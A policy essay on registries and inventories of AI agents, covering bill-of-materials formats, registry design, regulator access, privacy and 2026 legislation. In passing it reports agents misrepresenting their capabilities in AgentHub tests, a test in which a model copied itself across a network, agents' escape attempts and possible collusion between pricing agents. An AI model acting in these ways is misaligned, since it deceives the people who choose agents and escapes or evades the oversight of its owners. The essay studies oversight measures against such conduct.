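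AgentHub has the best fields for permissions. Its records list whether an agent needs access to the network, files or particular tools, much as an Android app declares the permissions it needs on a phone. But the publisher writes the record, and a customer may grant the agent more or less access than the record lists. Publishers can also exaggerate. In early tests of AgentHub's search system, Pautsch and colleagues noticed agents misrepresenting their capabilities, which could help them get chosen.

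SPDX and CycloneDX began as standards for software bills of materials, which list the components in a program, and both can now describe AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations tend to choose SPDX for licences and the origin of components, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. These records are well suited to showing what a model is made from. If someone discovered poisoned examples in a public dataset, a bill of materials could show which models were trained on it.

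SPDX 3.0 covers little about deployments. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who had not helped to write the standard, and found that it could represent everything the practitioners asked for except details of configuration and deployment. The working group had postponed those details to version 3.1 because they were difficult to capture. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) tries to close part of this gap with AI agents that update the bill of materials to reflect what a program uses when it runs.

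Dutta and Moharir compared bills of materials on 16 kinds of information. Software bills of materials scored 1, two kinds of AI bills of materials scored 1.5 and 2, and their own format scored 14. They chose the 16 kinds themselves, and 13 of them concern agents' behaviour or oversight, so their format was bound to do well. The comparison is more useful for showing what the older formats lack, such as tool permissions, credential scope and human approval.

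These formats are also still changing. The MCP Registry appeared as a preview in September 2025, and Model Context Protocol warned users to expect changes that would break their software. The A2A card moved to a different web address in July 2025, and version 1.0 replaced its single address for the agent with a list, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* shows that Google's agent directory has to accept both the old and new versions. A law that named one of these formats could be out of date before it took effect. A safer law would specify the information and let a regulator publish and revise the format.

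### How strong is the evidence of demand?

Elsayed and Jones found that practitioners almost universally want an agent inventory, which is the best-known evidence that such records would be welcome. The finding comes from the study's ten interviews, not its survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. Elsayed and Jones do not say how many of the ten interviewees agreed or how they were recruited. They thank experts at Credo AI, their employer, for sharing their views, so some of the interviewees may have been colleagues.

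In the reported survey, about 80 per cent of the executives rated automatic safeguards that block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76 per cent said the same of audit trails. Neither figure shows that the executives wanted an inventory, although it would be hard to apply a safeguard to an agent nobody knew about.

The interviews are more informative about what a record should contain. Besides an inventory and dependency graphs, interviewees wanted to know how independently each agent acts and to see evidence of "least privilege", meaning no more access than its job requires. The approval field gives some idea of an agent's independence. The permission and last-use fields together give some evidence of least privilege, since an agent probably does not need a permission it has not used for six months.

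### Would more fields mean worse data?

Each extra field is another that busy people may leave empty or fill with a guess. Federal agencies have struggled to complete the required fields for their networked devices, and there is no reason to expect a clinic to do better when recording its AI systems. If people got each field right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 70 per cent of entries with seven fields would be entirely correct, compared with only 21 per cent of entries with 30 fields.

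An entry can be useful even if it contains errors. For example, staff can still find a compromised connector when the purpose field is wrong. Long forms take time, and people who resent them may stop reporting new deployments, which would be worse than missing some details.

The group behind SPDX's AI format faced the same choice and put adoption ahead of completeness. It considered 103 fields and kept 36, although its counts for the two parts of the format, 20 and 18, add up to 38. Only 11 are compulsory. The group chose them partly because real projects were likely to have the information already.

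An AI registry could follow the same principle and have software fill most of the core. For a deployment on systems the organisation controls, most of the fields have an obvious source:

- The identity system can supply the identifier and the source, target, permission and credential of many connections.
- Model API logs can supply the provider, the model and usually its version.
- Activity logs can supply the date of last use and show whether the deployment is still running.
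- The target's existing security label can supply the class of data, so staff need to classify a database only once, however many agents use it.

People would then mainly have to name the owner, explain the purpose and approve the connections. Software should not make these judgements for them, though it can suggest an owner by looking up who created the deployment.

Some of this automation already exists. Microsoft's software can automatically assign identities to agents built on its own platforms and update an agent's sponsor. Elsayed and Jones want governance software to fill in a card for each agent using data from the platform that runs it. Automation works less well for outside products. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that at one large software company, web searches and public data sources could fill only 40 per cent of the fields in bills of materials for other companies' models.

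Automatic updates can also make an entry look more current than it is. If software refreshed the whole entry every night, the last confirmed date would always be recent, even if the named owner had left two years ago. That date should therefore change only when a person checks the owner and purpose.

Everything beyond the core can be optional, or compulsory only for deployments that could do serious harm. The entry for an agent that pays suppliers might need to include its spending limit and emergency stop, while the entry for a tool that suggests meeting times would not. Pautsch and colleagues use a similar structure in AgentHub, with a required core and optional extensions for different kinds of agent.

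People filling in a registry entry need an honest way to leave a field unanswered. If a form required a model name, someone who didn't know it would probably enter the most famous one. Dutta and Moharir's format accepts "unknown" as a value. A hospital that does not know which model its note-taking vendor uses could enter that, and its security officer could search for every "unknown" and ask the vendors before an incident forced her to.

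## Who should keep the registry, and who should see it?

The hospital's security officer could deal with the compromised calendar connector using records kept only at the hospital. A health regulator would want to know which other hospitals used the same connector. It could find out by inspecting each hospital's records when needed, receiving live data on a dashboard, requiring every hospital to file entries in a central register, or getting reports from the companies that run the models.

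### Four ways to let a regulator look

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | What the regulator can learn | How a false or missing entry comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal record, shown on request | The organisation | The full record, but for one organisation at a time | An audit, a whistleblower or an incident |
| Live dashboard | The organisation and the government | What the monitoring tools can see now, across all who report | New data that contradict the entry |
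| Central register | The organisation for filing, the registrar for checking | Totals and shared suppliers, as of the last filing | Comparison with other organisations' filings |
| Reports from model providers | The providers, and probably their customers through prices | Which accounts use which models, and how heavily | Comparison with the customers' own records |

HHS's proposed rule uses the first arrangement. It costs the government little, and the detailed map stays with the people who need it most. But a regulator may rarely ask to see it. Audits on the scale of those HHS ran in 2016 and 2017 would reach roughly one in 9,000 of the organisations the new rule would cover, so HHS would probably discover a careless inventory only after a breach. To trace one connector, it would have to write to every hospital and wait for replies.

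A dashboard would remove the wait and expose some stale entries, such as an agent listed as retired that still logs in every night. CISA can run one for federal agencies partly because it supplies many of the monitoring tools. To do the same for private hospitals, a government would have to buy similar tools or make the hospitals buy them, and officials could then continuously monitor private networks.

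Entries in a central register are only as current as the last filing, but the regulator can compare what two organisations report about the same connection. If a hospital and its vendor both filed the maps that HHS proposes, software could check that they agreed. If each independently left out 10 per cent of their shared connections, 18 per cent would appear in only one filing, giving the regulator a reason to ask about them, and 1 per cent would appear in neither. The real share missing from both would probably be higher, because neither organisation may have recorded a link that a doctor and a salesman set up informally. Comparison also can't reveal an omitted link between a hospital's agent and the hospital's own database, because there is no second organisation to report it.

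Model providers could report on thousands of customers without relying on them to be organised or honest. If a provider reported twelve accounts for a hospital that had declared nine, the regulator would know to ask about the other three.

The closest published proposal seems to be the "model deployment card" described by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who drew on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. AI companies could publish a card every quarter, with statistics on how customers use and misuse their models and on events inside the company, such as agents' attempts to escape. Most of the data already exists, so the cards should be fairly cheap to produce. They would be voluntary at first, and companies could reserve some details for auditors or regulators. But the cards would mostly contain totals, so a regulator might learn that misuse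 of a model had doubled without learning which hospitals used it.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) suggests that companies renting out computing power could help with models that organisations run themselves, out of the providers' sight, since large deployments use enough computing power to be noticeable. These companies would not notice a clinic running one agent on its own server.

### Starting from the agent

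Someone who receives a suspicious payment request from an unknown agent does not know whose inventory to ask for. Several research proposals address this by making the agent itself traceable.

Chan and colleagues assess three measures. The first is an identifier that the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, attaches to some of the agent's outputs, for example as a header on each request to a bank's software. The identifier may show only that the sender is an AI agent, or it may specify which agent. It can also link to an "agent card", which might list the underlying model's test results, the agent's tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator heard that an agent was running financial scams, it could take the identifier from the transactions, find the matching card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

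The other two measures are real-time monitoring, which detects problems as they happen, and activity logs, which help investigators reconstruct them later. Monitoring can reveal problems that no single inventory would contain. If five companies' pricing agents colluded, each company's inventory could correctly list one pricing agent, and only someone who saw all five companies' prices would notice the pattern. Chan and colleagues wanted more research on all three measures before anyone adopted them.

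Kolt, a legal scholar and one of Chan's co-authors, surveys such measures in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, his survey also includes identifiers comparable to business registrations. He points out that developers can design agents to record their own activities in detail, which makes them easier to follow than human agents in some respects. An investigator could learn from those records what an agent did, whereas an inventory shows only what it was able to do. But agents work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring to keep up. In the published version, Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work when nobody can interpret an agent's decisions.

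In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) treats registration more like founding a company. He proposes three tiers. The first requires a basic identifier, and the second adds a fuller record. The third, full registration, would also require the deployer to post a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and to adopt a Ricardian contract, an agreement that both people and software can read, to settle disputes. Deployers in the second and third tiers would get limited liability, which courts could remove in cases of abuse. Werbach expects the records to make insurance for agents possible and the benefits to attract deployers without a government mandate.

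An outsider dealing with a fully registered agent would learn whether there is money to compensate him if things go wrong, which he could not learn from any internal inventory. But a deployer that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to register, because limited liability is worth most to a company that expects victims to trace harm back to it.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a scheme that works more like a number plate. An agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, registers it with a third party and receives a pseudonymous identifier. A shop could check that the identifier existed without learning the principal's name, while a bank could demand proof of the agent's authority before moving a large sum. If the agent caused harm, the registry could reveal the principal through a legal process. Hadfield and colleagues believe industry could start building this on existing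 standards, without a new law or agency.

There is less agreement about who should run such a registry. *How to Count AIs* proposes extending the state registries that already record American companies. *Law at the Speed of AI*, which promotes its authors' own registry design, says a government could run a register or accredit an independent one. Either way, the registrar should be independent of every company that operates or deploys agents, so nobody has to rely on a vendor's word about its own products.

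None of these schemes would register an agent that has no owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an Anthropic test in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Nobody would file an entry for such a copy. The paper says banks, cloud companies and other services should refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would leave the copies with fewer places to get money or computing power. That would work only if most legitimate agents were registered, because otherwise the services would turn away ordinary customers.

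### Would a central register be a gift to attackers?

A complete list of which agents can change which databases in every hospital in the country would save an intruder a great deal of work. Governments do lose control of such files. In January 2024, an intruder broke into the online system where CISA kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, but warned the plants that their documents might have been exposed.

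The usual reply is to store less information centrally. A central register could list each deployment's name, suppliers, outside connectors and contact, while the hospital kept the records of permissions and internal links. The regulator could still find every hospital that used a compromised connector and ask only those hospitals for their maps. CISA does something similar for devices at the edge of federal networks. According to ExecutiveGov, BOD 26-02 orders agencies to inventory these devices, identify any that vendors no longer support and report the findings.

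*Law at the Speed of AI* would keep even less, only identities and a basic legal record in a "name-blind" form. That would protect the hospitals better, but the regulator could no longer search for a connector. A list of suppliers has some value to attackers, since anyone who found a flaw in one supplier's product would know whom to attack. Keeping the list still seems the better compromise for incident response, because the regulator needs it to warn the victims.

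### Trade secrets and staff activity

A rival could learn what a drug company was working on from an entry showing that the company had connected an agent to a particular set of trial data. Entries can also expose employees. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do much of what people now do, information about agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or deployers could abuse for surveillance. Some providers had already promised business customers not to keep logs, apart from short-term storage in some cases, and a law requiring detailed logs would force them to break those promises.

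Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records an official can see and in how much detail. In a registry, officials could normally see only totals, such as the number of hospitals with agents that can order drugs. Researchers might get entries without names. An investigator who wanted a named hospital's record would have to give a compelling reason, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. Hadfield and colleagues propose that a neutral third party hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it only through due process of law.

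The EU's AI database already has a section closed to the public. When access is restricted, a patient or competitor who comes across an unregistered system cannot tell that it is missing from the registry. A registry could restore some of that scrutiny by letting anyone check whether a system is registered without showing them the rest of the entry.

### Can small organisations keep up?

A 2021 US law required tens of millions of companies, most of them small, to report their real owners to a Treasury register. Most only had to file a short form, but after lawsuits and complaints about the burden, the Treasury exempted all domestic companies in March 2025. An AI registry could meet similar resistance, since it would require more information and more frequent updates.

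A threshold based on risk makes more sense than an exemption for small organisations, because a three-person firm can run an agent that moves millions of dollars. HHS refused to exempt small providers from one of its proposed requirements on the grounds that criminals would exploit the gap. Chan and colleagues think the amount of information collected should grow with the risk of the activity, and they point to the US regulator of futures markets, which collects identifying details on traders whose transactions exceed a set level. For AI agents, the trigger could be permission to send payments, delete records or read medical histories.

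A clinic would still have to work out which of its agents had to be registered. Automatic reporting would help, because a platform that hosts the clinic's agents already stores their permissions and could file the entries itself. The clinic would then have to name an owner and check the result. It would need to file by hand for anything outside the platform, so the law might also push small organisations towards the largest suppliers.

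### Would regulators use the data?

*Who Governs the Machine?* claims that many legislators and regulators writing AI rules do not understand how identity and access controls work. It does not measure how common this is, but OMB's unverified counts of device waivers suggest that collecting data is easier than checking it.

Software can do much of the checking, as the data-quality tests on the EU's DORA registers show, and nobody would need to read most entries until an incident occurred. But staff have to follow up on what the software finds. If hospitals and vendors filed 100,000 shared connections and 18 per cent appeared on only one side, as in the example above, officials would have 18,000 discrepancies to resolve. A regulator with ten investigators would have to focus on the connections that could do the most damage. It might do better to start with a small register of high-risk deployments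 than to collect everything and leave it unread.

Desai and Riedl, a lawyer and a computer scientist, doubt that AI agents need new rules modelled on those for human agents. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises their view that technical infrastructure already constrains AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law constrains human ones. They want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes. That would help the person in charge of an agent but do little for a stranger who needs to find out who that person is.

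### Bills and guidance in 2026

The American bill closest to an inventory duty is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September 2026. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding every AI agent on an organisation's systems and keeping a continuous inventory of them. The standards would also cover verifying who built and operates each agent, monitoring it in real time and revoking its access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026).

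The bill would give NIST a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The sponsors' summary mentions no central register, so the inventory would stay inside the organisation. Supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security products and could gain customers from the bill.

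Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act takes the central-register approach, but only for agents that act for users on large online platforms. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that registered agents and their providers would have to keep real-time records of each agent's actions and show them to the user. Platforms with at least 50 million US customers would report breaches of their security standards to the Federal Trade Commission, which would also set up a complaints procedure. Users and platforms could therefore expose a provider whose agent did not behave as registered, and the commission could remove it from the register. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, penalties could be calculated per user, and NIST would identify or develop ways for others to check an agent's registration.

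The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in July, is narrower still. It would require AI-powered web crawlers, which collect pages automatically, to disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). The crawler's operator would not have to list its other agents.

Official guidance has so far concentrated on standards. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that NIST launched an initiative in February to help industry develop common methods for agents' identity and security. JetStream Security, a vendor, wants CISA to go further and issue a binding directive requiring federal civilian agencies to keep a continuous inventory of their AI agents, models, tools and datasets. CISA could add this requirement to its existing directives fairly easily, though it has limited power to make agencies comply.

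Other governments are considering legal identities for AI. According to Hadfield and colleagues, a bill in Argentina's Congress would let people create and own companies run entirely by agents. Fortune (2026) published an argument for a similar Delaware proposal, the "artificial intelligence company". These proposals could put some agents on a company register, but they aren't designed to list the agents that an ordinary business uses. In October, Vietnam's government presented a draft law to the National Assembly that would extend electronic identities to software and digital services, and allow each to be linked to its owner or lawful manager. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the draft provides no way to check whether an agent is acting within its owner's authority.
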